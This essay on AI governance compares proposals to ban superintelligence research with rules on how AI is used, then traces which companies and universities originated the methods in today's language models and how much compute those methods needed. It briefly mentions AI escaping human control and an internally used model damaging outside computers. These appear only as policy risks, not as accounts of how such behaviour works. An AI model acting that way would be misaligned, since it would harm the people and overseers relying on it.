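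Researchers could instead move to a country outside the agreement. The coalition would respond by denying those countries chips and sanctioning them, and as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence. Scher would also consider adapting the measures governments use to stop intelligence staff from defecting. The nuclear precedent is somewhat encouraging. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that advanced nuclear research did not move to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But nuclear weapons research depends on enriched material and plants that are easy to spot, while an AI researcher can carry a method across a border in their head. Denying chips would do more to stop the new host from building a frontier model than to stop the research.

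### How much slowing is enough, and what it would cost

A ban could be worth having even if it didn't stop all progress. Scher and colleagues expect some to continue, so the technical body would test models trained below the 10^24 limit and lower the thresholds as capabilities rose. If the ban halved the pace of progress, to a factor of about 1.7 a year, the 16-chip limit would take five years to shrink to one chip, instead of two and a half. For it to take 25 years, the ban would have to hold the yearly factor down to about 1.12.

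A modest slowdown is therefore enough only for people who want a short pause. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. Such a long agreement requires stopping nearly all progress, including the small improvements that are hardest to define and detect.

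Restricting research would mean forgoing what better general-purpose models could have done in the meantime. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks, along with losses to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and surveillance powers that a government could abuse. People could still use existing models and develop AI for particular tasks, which would preserve much of today's value. But these exemptions would do little to preserve the largest gains in medicine and science if those gains depend on more capable general models. Scher illustrates the economic stakes with the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-depleting chemicals when their market was worth about $10 billion. At the time of the talk, the chip designer Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. Yearly sales and company value are different measures, but the gap gives some idea of the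 opposition to expect.

MIRI's researchers accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is probably human extinction, and they argue that even a 10% chance of it would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that surpasses humans at every task at 10% or more. A worldwide ban on a broad field of research is much harder to justify for someone who puts the risk at 1%, or who doubts that a pause would reduce it.

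## The case for regulating how AI is used

Supporters of regulating use expect better methods to keep appearing and spreading no matter what governments do. They would leave researchers alone and put legal duties on the companies that sell AI products and the organisations that use them.

### Harm depends on context

In a statement to the US Senate, the computer scientist Andrew Ng distinguished a technology from its applications. The electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. A TIME article making the same case also lists dialysis machines and guided bombs as applications. Lawmakers can define what makes a blender safe, but they can say little about the safety of a motor without knowing what it will drive.

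The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe an attacker who uses a model to scan social media profiles, choose a target at a large company and write that person a convincing email. Each task looks innocent, and only the attacker's code connects them. Because the model can't distinguish fraud from marketing, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on mail filters, secure browsers and staff training, which also work against emails written by people.

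A training method is a further step removed from harm. The Muon optimiser reduces the compute needed to train a model equally whether the model reads X-rays or writes fraudulent emails, so a regulator would learn nothing about either use by studying Muon.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on large AI models. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He added that smaller, specialised models might prove just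 as dangerous.

The veto only partly supports regulating use. Testing every model for dangerous capabilities, whatever its size, would also deal with the problem of small models. And Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

A Lawfare article replies that governments regulate most safety-critical technologies at several stages. American aviation officials approve a new aeroplane before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it and how it must be maintained. The comparison is imperfect because a general-purpose model has thousands of purposes to test for, while an airliner has one. But a few capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, are dangerous in almost any setting. The argument that risk depends on context is weakest for these capabilities, because testers can look for them before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

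### Research is hard to police

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that controls on development cannot work. Many organisations already publish their complete code, data and training methods, and a government or rich company can easily afford to train a leading model. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers, and surveillance would become more severe.

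MIRI's researchers start from the same fact and conclude that governments must restrict research, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not rely on restrictions at all. They disagree more about whether the danger justifies the surveillance than about the technology.

Progress may also spread across more developers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that if companies could no longer advance mainly by scaling up pretraining, more of them would reach the frontier by different routes. Regulators could then no longer assume they knew which few developers to watch.

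This is a strong objection to a research ban, which has to cover anyone with an idea and a few chips. It is weaker against rules on very large training runs, because those rules control access to chips rather than knowledge.

### Controls concentrate power

Licences and similar controls would leave fewer companies with powerful models. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this situation to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at the licensed companies would have the access needed to study the models' safety in depth.

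They also argue from liberal principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a forecast that AI will escape human control is such a belief, because nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely that is.

Their remedy includes wide access to AI and support for open-weight models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who thinks such a system is likely within a few years therefore has reason to accept the concentration of power that the remedy is meant to prevent. Their preference for rules on use depends partly on their forecast that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did.

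### The European Union's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on use. It classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use is on a list. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first, and CV-sorting, exam-scoring and credit-scoring software as examples of the second. The same language model could fall under the high-risk rules when an employer uses it to rank job applicants, but not when a cook uses it to plan a menu.

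Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out how the provider must manage risk, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* lists the provider's other duties. Together they work roughly like this:

1. The provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended purpose and from foreseeable misuse.
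2. It reduces those risks through design where it can, and gives users the information and training they need to handle the rest.
3. Before sale, it tests the system against measures and thresholds fixed in advance.
4. It completes an official conformity assessment, registers the system where required and attaches the CE mark, which European products carry to show that they meet EU rules.
5. After sale, it reviews data on how the system performs, keeps the logs under its control and corrects faults.

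None of these steps depends on training compute, although the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start with the listed uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will enforce the rules. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one standard, on quality management.

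Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the duties themselves excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, because they only give the EU more time. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour rules on use, doubt that lawmakers can classify whole fields as risky. An insurer might use AI to reject claims or to read scanned forms, and the risks of those two uses differ more than the risks of insurance and banking do. In Europe, rules on use have also fallen behind schedule, and it is too early to tell whether they prevent harm.

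A newer ban separates use from research more clearly. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited the sale of AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. But the EU states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the ability to generate or alter images. A researcher can still publish a better image generator, and whoever turns it into a product has to add the safeguards.

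### Models that never leave the laboratory

The high-risk duties apply once a provider sells a system or puts it into service, and AI research is not one of the listed uses. A company could therefore let a new model write code and run experiments internally for months without meeting any of these duties. During that time, someone could steal the model, or the model could damage computers outside the company.

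Incident reporting might reveal such cases, and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models include a reporting duty. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty has important limits, and that events like a recent one involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty according to its purpose.

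Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved itself on less important work, so a system that behaves badly would fail early. This argument is reassuring about banks and hospitals but less so about AI companies, which compete to deploy their newest models and may be the first to give them real responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency duties for developers and legal protection for whistleblowers.

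Lawmakers could close much of this gap by treating internal research as a regulated use. The company would then count as the user of its own model and would have to test it, limit its access and report accidents. In practice, this would closely resemble the company-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

### Liability

Liability law applies after harm has occurred. An injured person can sue, and a court can order the company to pay. That prospect gives companies a reason to prevent harm without a regulator having to specify how.

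The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products sold after 9 December 2026, an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If an AI system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link.

Supporters of regulating use disagree about how far liability should extend up the supply chain. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general hold developers liable for harm caused by models they directly controlled. Ng's letter *Blenders Versus Bombs* objected that a developer might have to pay if someone else used its model to cause $500 million in damage, even though no developer could be sure of preventing that. But a company that builds a product on a model often can't inspect or repair the model itself. If only that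 company is liable, the developer has less reason to fix a flaw that it alone could find.

A larger difficulty is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its developer is worth $5 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $5 million. It would lose money on a $20 million precaution that eliminated the risk, even though society would gain a net $80 million. Kolt (2024) argues more generally that AI companies underinvest in safety because they compete fiercely and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause.

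Narayanan and Kapoor also see liability as limited, because the cause of a harm is often hard to prove and fear of lawsuits can deter useful products. They turn to safety rules for each industry, backed by the power to revoke a licence to operate. Such rules can prevent harm that no court could compensate, but only if a regulator has foreseen the harm and the dangerous system belongs to a regulated industry.

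### How rules on use could change research

Rules on use change which products make money, and companies put more research into products that sell. If hospitals may buy only systems that perform reliably in tests, developers have a reason to look for more reliable methods. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded faster than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. They think it fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. Clear rules can also enlarge a market, as they did for small drones after American regulators set requirements in 2016. These are individual cases, and Cruise might have failed anyway.

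Data protection law provides broader evidence, because a rule on the use of data apparently changed what developers chose to build. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters that followed. The law affected the whole store at once, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes that year, but the drop is very large.

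Unlike an app, an algorithmic advance is a method that many products can share. Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a closer case in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied only a raw material, because the implant maker was bankrupt. Big suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patents on implants fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices, but patents on the materials themselves did not fall significantly.

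General training methods are more like the materials than the implants. Strict rules for hospitals might reduce the number of medical AI products, but an optimiser that halves training costs would keep almost all its value because developers would still use it for everything else. Rules on use can steer research towards reliability in particular products, but they probably have little effect on the overall pace of algorithmic progress. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this because they consider that pace "not directly relevant to the question of impacts", but MIRI's researchers could not accept it because the pace determines how long limits on hardware would work.

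### Open-weight models and defence

Once anyone can download a model, the developer can't withdraw it or watch how people use it. A company that builds a medical product on the model still has to obey the rules for medical products, but a criminal who runs it on a private machine is already breaking the law and won't comply with product rules either.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks wherever they come from. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and payments to people who report software flaws. To protect against biological attacks, they would improve screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials. An attacker who gets instructions from a model still needs materials,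 equipment and practical skill.

The history of software security offers some support for regulating how AI is used. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems being tested. But defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them, and a small hospital may take months to install a repair that an attacker can study in a day.

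Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI may again upset the balance between attack and defence, as happened in the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. They also concede that slow adoption, which gives regulators time to deal with ordinary products, doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before using a model. They admit that governments have invested little in resilience, which needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies.

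They accept that limiting access to a new model can help in the short run. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so a restriction delays wider access to similar capabilities only by that long. Whether the delay helps depends on the defence. A software company can repair a serious flaw in a few months, but a country could not build a working system to screen DNA orders in that time unless it had already started.

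## Which organisations produced the advances in use today

Companies originated most of the methods used in language models whose training is public, and six large companies originated most of those. Universities and smaller firms originated about three in ten of the methods. Universities are far ahead, however, in counts of research papers and citations. A regulator who counted methods would therefore expect rules on large developers to cover most discovery, but counting papers would suggest that those rules miss most of it.

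### Tracing methods back from the largest models

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traces the methods used in ten language models to their first publications to find out who produced them. The ten models used the most training compute among those with public documentation by 1 June 2023.

The researchers took candidate methods from a survey of the field. The list covered pretraining and later stages such as instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They credited each method to the earliest paper or preprint that introduced it, then checked each model's documentation for signs that its developers had used the method.

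Developers had adopted Google's methods most often, even excluding those of DeepMind, which was largely independent of Google's other labs until 2023. OpenAI's methods had about a third as many adoptions as Google's, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's. Google's methods included the Transformer, and OpenAI's included instruction tuning and ways of teaching a model a task through examples in the prompt. Google, OpenAI and Meta together produced most of the methods on the list.

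Counting adoptions favours old, basic methods, because a method that every model uses scores ten times as much as one that a single developer has just adopted. It also favours companies that build large models, which tend to adopt their own work, and Google had built one of the largest, PaLM. The ranking covers only companies, so it doesn't measure how much universities contributed.

The count is also out of date, because it ends before DeepSeek or Moonshot had released a model. Cottier and colleagues found that, at that time, leading Chinese companies other than SenseTime received far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft.

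### Thirty-six methods in two open-weight models

Barnett's 2025 catalogue, the source of the compute estimates for the Transformer and ZeRO, includes methods from universities and a Chinese developer. Barnett chose Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were the most capable open-weight models at their release and their developers had described the training in detail. Both models build on earlier ones, so Barnett worked through the reports on five models and listed the pretraining methods that the developers had used. The list also includes work that a developer cited as the inspiration for a change of its own, but it omits other methods, however widely cited.

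Llama 3 uses 24 of the 36 methods and DeepSeek-V3 uses 17, with five used in both. Barnett attributes 29 to industry and seven to academia. The United States produced 22 alone, one with Britain and one with France. China produced six, Britain three, and Germany, Canada and Singapore one each.

The balance between companies and universities varies with the type of method:

| Type of method | Industry | Academia |
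|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 7 | 1 |
| Data and tokenisation | 2 | 2 |
| Cheaper or faster calculation | 5 | 2 |
| Scaling rules | 2 | 0 |
| Spreading training over many chips | 8 | 1 |
| Training procedure | 5 | 1 |

Companies dominate most clearly in spreading training over many chips, which is hard to study without access to them. Universities did best in data and tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens. But the numbers are small enough that one productive researcher can change the pattern. Two of the seven academic papers share an author, Rico Sennrich.

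"Industry" also covers more than the companies a regulator would call frontier developers. Barnett's labels don't include employers, but the papers list them. Google, including DeepMind, produced seven of the 29 company entries, Meta six, DeepSeek five, Microsoft and Nvidia three each, and OpenAI one. The other four came from companies that few people would have thought to watch: Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese maker of business chatbots; Graphcore, a British chip designer; the Canadian laboratory of ServiceNow, a business software company; and the research arm of Sea, a Singaporean online shopping and games company. Six large companies account for 25 of the 36 methods, or 69%, and the remaining 11 came from universities and these four companies.

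Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own work. Five of DeepSeek-V3's 17 methods were DeepSeek's own, so the catalogue probably overstates China's share. Without those five, the only Chinese entry would be Zhuiyi's, and the academic share would rise from 19% to 23%. But excluding all five would overcorrect, because DeepSeek did invent some of them, including multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps in memory.

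Two of DeepSeek's five entries follow up on American work. OpenAI researchers had shown how to train a model to fill a gap in the middle of a text, and Barnett lists DeepSeek's confirmation of that result separately. Meta researchers had trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once before DeepSeek introduced its own version. The catalogue therefore contains fewer than 36 distinct ideas, and Barnett credits organisations for testing or adapting ideas as well as for originating them.

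Each paper gets a single sector label, which hides mixed teams. LLM.int8(), a method for running large models with less precise numbers to save memory, counts as industry, although its lead author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. DataComp-LM, a data study, counts as academic, although its large team included researchers from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. These choices affect the exact percentages but probably not the overall result. Moving five of the company entries to universities would still leave companies with 24 of the 36.

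The catalogue also gives every method equal weight, so the Transformer counts the same as a small improvement in how chips share work. The catalogue leaves out methods for the later stages of training.

### Counting papers and citations

Universities look much stronger in counts of publications. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It attributes 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions, about three-quarters of the total, and 1,425 to 163 companies. Academic institutions and companies both averaged around eight papers each, but output varied more among companies, and Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

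Researchers also count citations, because a published paper may not influence anybody. In a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Simon Rodriguez, Tim Hwang and Rebecca Gelles compared citations of machine learning papers from leading American companies and universities. Company papers attracted significantly more citations on average, but papers written only by university researchers had made up a stable majority of the 100 most-cited papers each year since 2010. Companies with a paper near the top had usually written it with a university.

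Academia also leads in more recent data. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, academia produced 68% of AI papers with a known affiliation in 2024 and industry 11%. Companies working without universities wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 and six of the top 100 of 2024. Google was credited on seven of those 2024 papers, so at least one must have been a collaboration.

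The fall from 19 to six could mean that companies were doing less important research or publishing less of it. The second explanation fits better, since industry's share of notable model releases kept growing over the same period. Citations also take years to accumulate, so the 2024 figure may still change.

Citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper, not whether anybody builds its method into a model. A survey article or a set of test images can collect thousands of citations without making any model cheaper to train. Conversely, a model can use a method from a paper that someone looking for important AI research would have had little reason to read when it came out. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses warp specialisation, in which different groups of threads on a chip do different jobs at the same time. Barnett traces this technique to a 2014 paper from Stanford, where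 researchers had developed it for simulating combustion.

Databases also make mistakes about which organisation produced a paper. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAlex, the database that Stanford HAI also uses, credited a version of the AlexNet paper to OpenAI. The original 2012 paper had no company affiliation, but a journal reprinted it in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The error credited OpenAI with 18,199 citations. OpenAlex also initially failed to credit OpenAI with the paper on GPT-3, one of the company's best-known models.

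Cottier and colleagues removed the AlexNet reprint and added 82 missing papers to OpenAI's record. The additions raised OpenAI's total citations from about 13,000 to 20,000 but cut its yearly citations per author from 163 to 96, because they added many more authors. With corrections this large, small differences between companies in a citation ranking mean little. Such corrections are less likely to change the broad finding that universities write most of the highly cited papers, because it is based on data from hundreds of institutions.

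### Counting notable models

Companies also dominate counts of finished models. Using Epoch AI's database, Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, five to collaborations between industry and academia, and one to academia alone. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

Counts of notable AI systems by affiliation reflect who can afford to train models more than who has new ideas. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* lists Epoch AI's criteria. A model is notable if it improved on the state of the art, had many citations, had more than a million monthly users, was historically significant, or cost more than a million dollars to train. An expensive model therefore qualifies even if it contains no new method. A university group that invents a better optimiser and tests it on a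 small model may not appear, while a company that uses the optimiser gets credit for each notable model it trains.

The count also changes as Epoch AI adds models. The full Stanford chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary gives 59 and 35. Both versions support the conclusion that companies in two countries build most leading models.

### Where individual methods came from

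The histories of individual methods show how work passes between organisations, which a count that gives each method one label cannot show. They also extend the evidence beyond the end of Barnett's catalogue, to 2026.

#### Rotary position embeddings

A Transformer compares tokens with one another, but the comparison itself contains no information about their order. Rotary position embeddings add this information by rotating the lists of numbers that represent each token. The angle of rotation depends on the token's position. If q and k represent the tokens at positions m and n, and R is the rotation, then

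(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k).

The result depends only on the distance between the two tokens, n − m, so the model treats a pair of neighbouring words the same way wherever it appears in the text.

Jianlin Su and five co-authors developed rotary embeddings at Zhuiyi. Barnett dates the method to February 2021, but the journal version of the paper came out only in February 2024. Meta and DeepSeek adopted the method, and Meta researchers later altered the speed of rotation so that models could handle longer texts. DeepSeek still uses it in V4.

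Jordan and colleagues note on their project page that Su has since moved to Moonshot. Su was the second author of the study that made the Muon optimiser work on larger models, and also co-authored the work on Attention Residuals, a 2026 method from Moonshot's Kimi team that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) cites. A rule that covered only leading model developers would have missed Su's first major contribution and covered the later ones.

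#### FlashAttention

FlashAttention, which speeds up training by reducing how often a chip reads slow memory, came from Tri Dao, Daniel Fu and colleagues at Stanford, with a co-author from the University at Buffalo. It is a clear recent case of a university group changing how companies train large models.

But in December 2021, five months before the Stanford group's paper, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google had published a way to perform the same calculation with much less memory. The Stanford group produced an implementation that was also much faster on real chips. Barnett lists both papers among the sources of Llama 3, Google's under industry and Stanford's under academia. A historian could reasonably credit either organisation, depending on whether saving memory or saving time seems more important.

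#### Muon after its first year

Muon fits none of the usual sector labels well. Keller Jordan was an independent researcher, and at least one co-author, Jeremy Bernstein, was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The citation that Jordan and colleagues provide lists seven names and a personal website, but no employers. A database of journal articles might never have included Muon.

Moonshot's success in scaling Muon was partly luck. According to *Dion3* (2026), which presents a related optimiser that needs less computation, two popular training libraries happened to store data in a layout that suited Muon. The libraries have since dropped that layout. Moonshot's model also consisted mostly of small matrices, which kept Muon's extra calculations manageable, and the company divided the work among its chips in a way that needed little communication between them. Another developer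 trying Muon with different software might have concluded that it was impractical.

Other organisations have continued the work, including Essential AI, the company of Ashish Vaswani, first author of the Transformer paper. Jordan and colleagues credit it with showing that Muon works especially well when a model processes many tokens between updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports the same advantage on two models from Nvidia's Nemotron family, in training runs of up to about 5×10^22 FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, although one component still trained better with AdamW.

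DeepSeek has since changed Muon twice. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a two-stage calculation, in which eight quick steps bring the strengths of all directions close to one another and two more settle them precisely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes applying Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units a Transformer uses to compare tokens. DeepSeek found that this worked better than treating all the heads together, and notes that Zhipu had confirmed the benefit with GLM 5 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.

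#### Hyper-connections

DeepSeek built its V4 models with several methods it invented, including its compressed attention and its way of dividing a model into many small "experts", only a few of which process each token. It also used the Transformer from Google, rotary embeddings from Zhuiyi and the AdamW optimiser from the University of Freiburg. One of V4's main new components began at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

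In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole model. ByteDance's hyper-connections replace that signal with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them. If X is the set of parallel signals and F is the layer's calculation, the update is

X_new = B·X + C·F(A·X),

where A selects the layer's input, C distributes its output and B mixes the existing signals. This adds little computation. But DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. To see how this could happen, suppose that B makes the signal 5% larger in every layer. After 60 layers the signal would be almost 19 times its original size.

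DeepSeek solved this by requiring every entry in B to be at least zero and every row and column to add up to one. Such a matrix can mix the signals but cannot amplify them, and the same holds for any number of such matrices in sequence. The company enforces these constraints with 20 rounds of rescaling the rows and columns. ByteDance originated hyper-connections, which DeepSeek developed into a version it could use in a very large model.

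#### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot also improved on earlier work with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention in which the model keeps a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token. This greatly reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but the model needs a way to select which information to discard.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains how Moonshot's method relates to Gated DeltaNet, an earlier design by researchers at MIT and Nvidia. At each token, both methods let the old memory fade a little and then correct it:

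W_new = W_old·D + β·(r ⊗ k).

Here W is the memory, D controls the fading, k is the key under which the model stores new information, and r is the difference between the correct value and what the faded memory returns for that key. β sets the size of the correction. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the entire memory by one fading factor. Kimi Delta Attention gives each dimension of the key its own factor, so the model can forget some information quickly and keep the rest. If all the factors are equal, the two methods are identical.

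Moonshot's change is useful but modest, and it depends on a design that a university and a chip company had already published. Many Chinese advances since 2024 are similarly modest additions to published work, as are many American ones. Still, Chinese companies can no longer be described as minor contributors, as they were in 2023. DeepSeek and Moonshot now use each other's methods, and researchers elsewhere use them too.

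These cases show that large developers often improve a method that somebody else described first, or prove that it works. They can't establish what share of advances starts outside large companies, because people retell stories about surprising inventors more often than stories about a team at Google.

### Why the counts disagree

The counts differ in what they treat as originating an advance. Counting papers mostly measures who states ideas, which universities can do at low cost and have good reason to publish. Counting models measures who builds them, which requires a great deal of money. Barnett and Cottier credit whoever first published a method, but only if a leading developer later used it, which excludes most academic papers and most company papers.

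The counts also cover different fields. Stanford HAI's list of the most-cited papers covers all of AI, including computer vision and robotics, while Barnett's catalogue covers only the pretraining of two language models. Universities could lead AI research overall and still play a small part in language model pretraining, which is expensive.

Mixed teams account for some of the remaining difference. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale, is one of the two examples Cottier and colleagues give of Google's influence. All three authors, Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton, worked at the University of Toronto, and only Hinton also worked at Google. Counting by lead author would attribute the method to Toronto. It would be a collaboration under CSET's categories and under Epoch AI's rule for models, which classes work as joint if at least 30% of the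 authors come from each side.

The adoption counts are the best of these measures for a regulator who wants to know which methods reach powerful models. Barnett's catalogue is the better of the two counts because it includes universities and a Chinese developer, but it is based on only two models, both of which had open weights.

### Methods that companies have not published

None of these measures can detect a method that a company invented and kept secret. Barnett acknowledges that the catalogue misses innovations inside closed models. Its 36 methods include one from OpenAI and none from Anthropic, although these two companies now make the strongest public models. Training code would reveal many of the missing methods, but Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld it for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

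Secrecy probably makes the public record overstate outsiders' contributions. The record omits methods that only the large companies know, and it credits outsiders with ideas that a company may have had earlier. If a closed laboratory had been using something like Muon in 2022, the record would still credit Jordan's group with inventing it in 2024.

The number of unpublished methods is uncertain. Anthropic disclosed modest training compute for most of its 2026 models, which suggests that it has found efficient ways to train them, and it is unlikely to have published them all. However, DeepSeek built V4 from published methods and its own inventions, and by its own estimate came within months of the best closed models. If the closed companies' secret methods were worth several years of progress, DeepSeek would have had to find equivalents for most of them on its own.

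If the large closed developers used 36 unpublished methods, as many as Barnett found in public, and had invented all of them, the share from large companies would rise from 69% to 85%. Universities and smaller firms would still have originated 11 of the 72 methods.

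## How much computing power an advance needs

A small team can publish an important method but still needs chips to test it. Most of the methods in today's public models were first developed on modest hardware. But the most valuable of them, the Transformer, gives a far larger benefit on a large computer than on a small one.

### What discovery has taken

For each of the 36 methods in the catalogue of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments that the original paper reports. Some of the estimates are:

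| Method | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware capacity, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 2016 | 9×10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4×10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW | 2018 | 1.8×10^19 | unknown |
| RMSNorm (a simpler form of layer normalisation) | 2019 | 1.4×10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO | 2020 | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2×10^20 | 2.5 |

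The Transformer was trained on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Nine of the 36 methods, including ZeRO, took a negligible number of operations.

Total operations rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, excluding methods that used a negligible number of operations. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If operations and hardware capacity kept growing at these rates to 2028, the median method would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

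But these trends describe the computing power researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett found that teams with more hardware also performed more operations, as one would expect if researchers tend to use whatever hardware they have.

Barnett then tested how many of the methods a compute cap would have blocked, counting a method as blocked if its reported experiments exceeded the cap. A limit on operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have blocked only about half the methods. A hardware limit of eight H100s would also have blocked about half, and MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep twice that many chips unmonitored.

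Even these figures probably overstate the effect of a cap. Researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or run the same machine for longer. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that countries under American chip export controls probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

The estimates could also be too low because of what they omit: failed attempts, the earlier work that each method built on, closed companies' methods, the later stages of training, and most later tests at scale. Barnett thought that methods for the later stages might take less compute to develop, because the stages themselves used less, but warned that this could change.

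Failed experiments may be the largest omission. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their research computing budgets. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% paid for the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, final runs' share of actual operations would be higher than their share of spending.

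Even a large correction for unpublished experiments would change little for the early methods, though. If the Transformer's inventors had run ten times as many experiments as they published, eight H100s at full speed could repeat them all in about 14 hours. A correction of that size matters more for a recent method that already took hundreds of chips.

### One very large gain and many small ones

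Barnett's test gives every method the same weight, so blocking half of the methods could block nearly all of the progress or almost none of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much individual methods contributed, in order to explain an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

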